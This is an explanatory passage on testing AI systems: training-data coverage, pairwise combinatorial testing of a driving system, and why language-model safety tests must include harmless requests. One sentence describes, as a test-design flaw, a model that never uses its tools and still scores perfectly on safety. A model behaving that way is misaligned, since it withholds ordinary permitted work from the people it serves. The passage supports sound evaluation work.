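Developers can add missing combinations to the training data, as the coverage experiments suggest, or add examples of rare objects, as Wiedemer and colleagues recommend. They can find out which would help more by comparing a model's errors on common objects in new combinations with its errors on rare objects in familiar combinations.

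Testers can also cover pairs of conditions systematically. Suppose a driving system faces 20 conditions, such as weather and type of road user, with five values each. These give about 95 trillion full combinations but only 4,750 pairs of values. Each test case covers 190 pairs, and a suitable set of 125 cases includes every pair five times.

Such a set can still miss a failure that requires three conditions at once. A car might correctly handle a person pushing a bicycle at a crosswalk, a person without a bicycle away from one, and a cyclist riding along the road, but fail when a person pushes a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. The list of conditions may also be incomplete, especially if the software's designers write it, because they may omit the same conditions they overlooked in the design. Reports from operators and users are therefore a valuable check.

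Safety tests for language models have to check actions as well as words, and they have to include harmless requests. Without harmless requests, a model that never uses its tools would get a perfect safety score.

A system that passes many tests can still fail in rare cases. If it fails in 1 per cent of cases, it has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 randomly chosen ones. This calculation applies only to cases like those sampled, and a deployed system may meet different ones.
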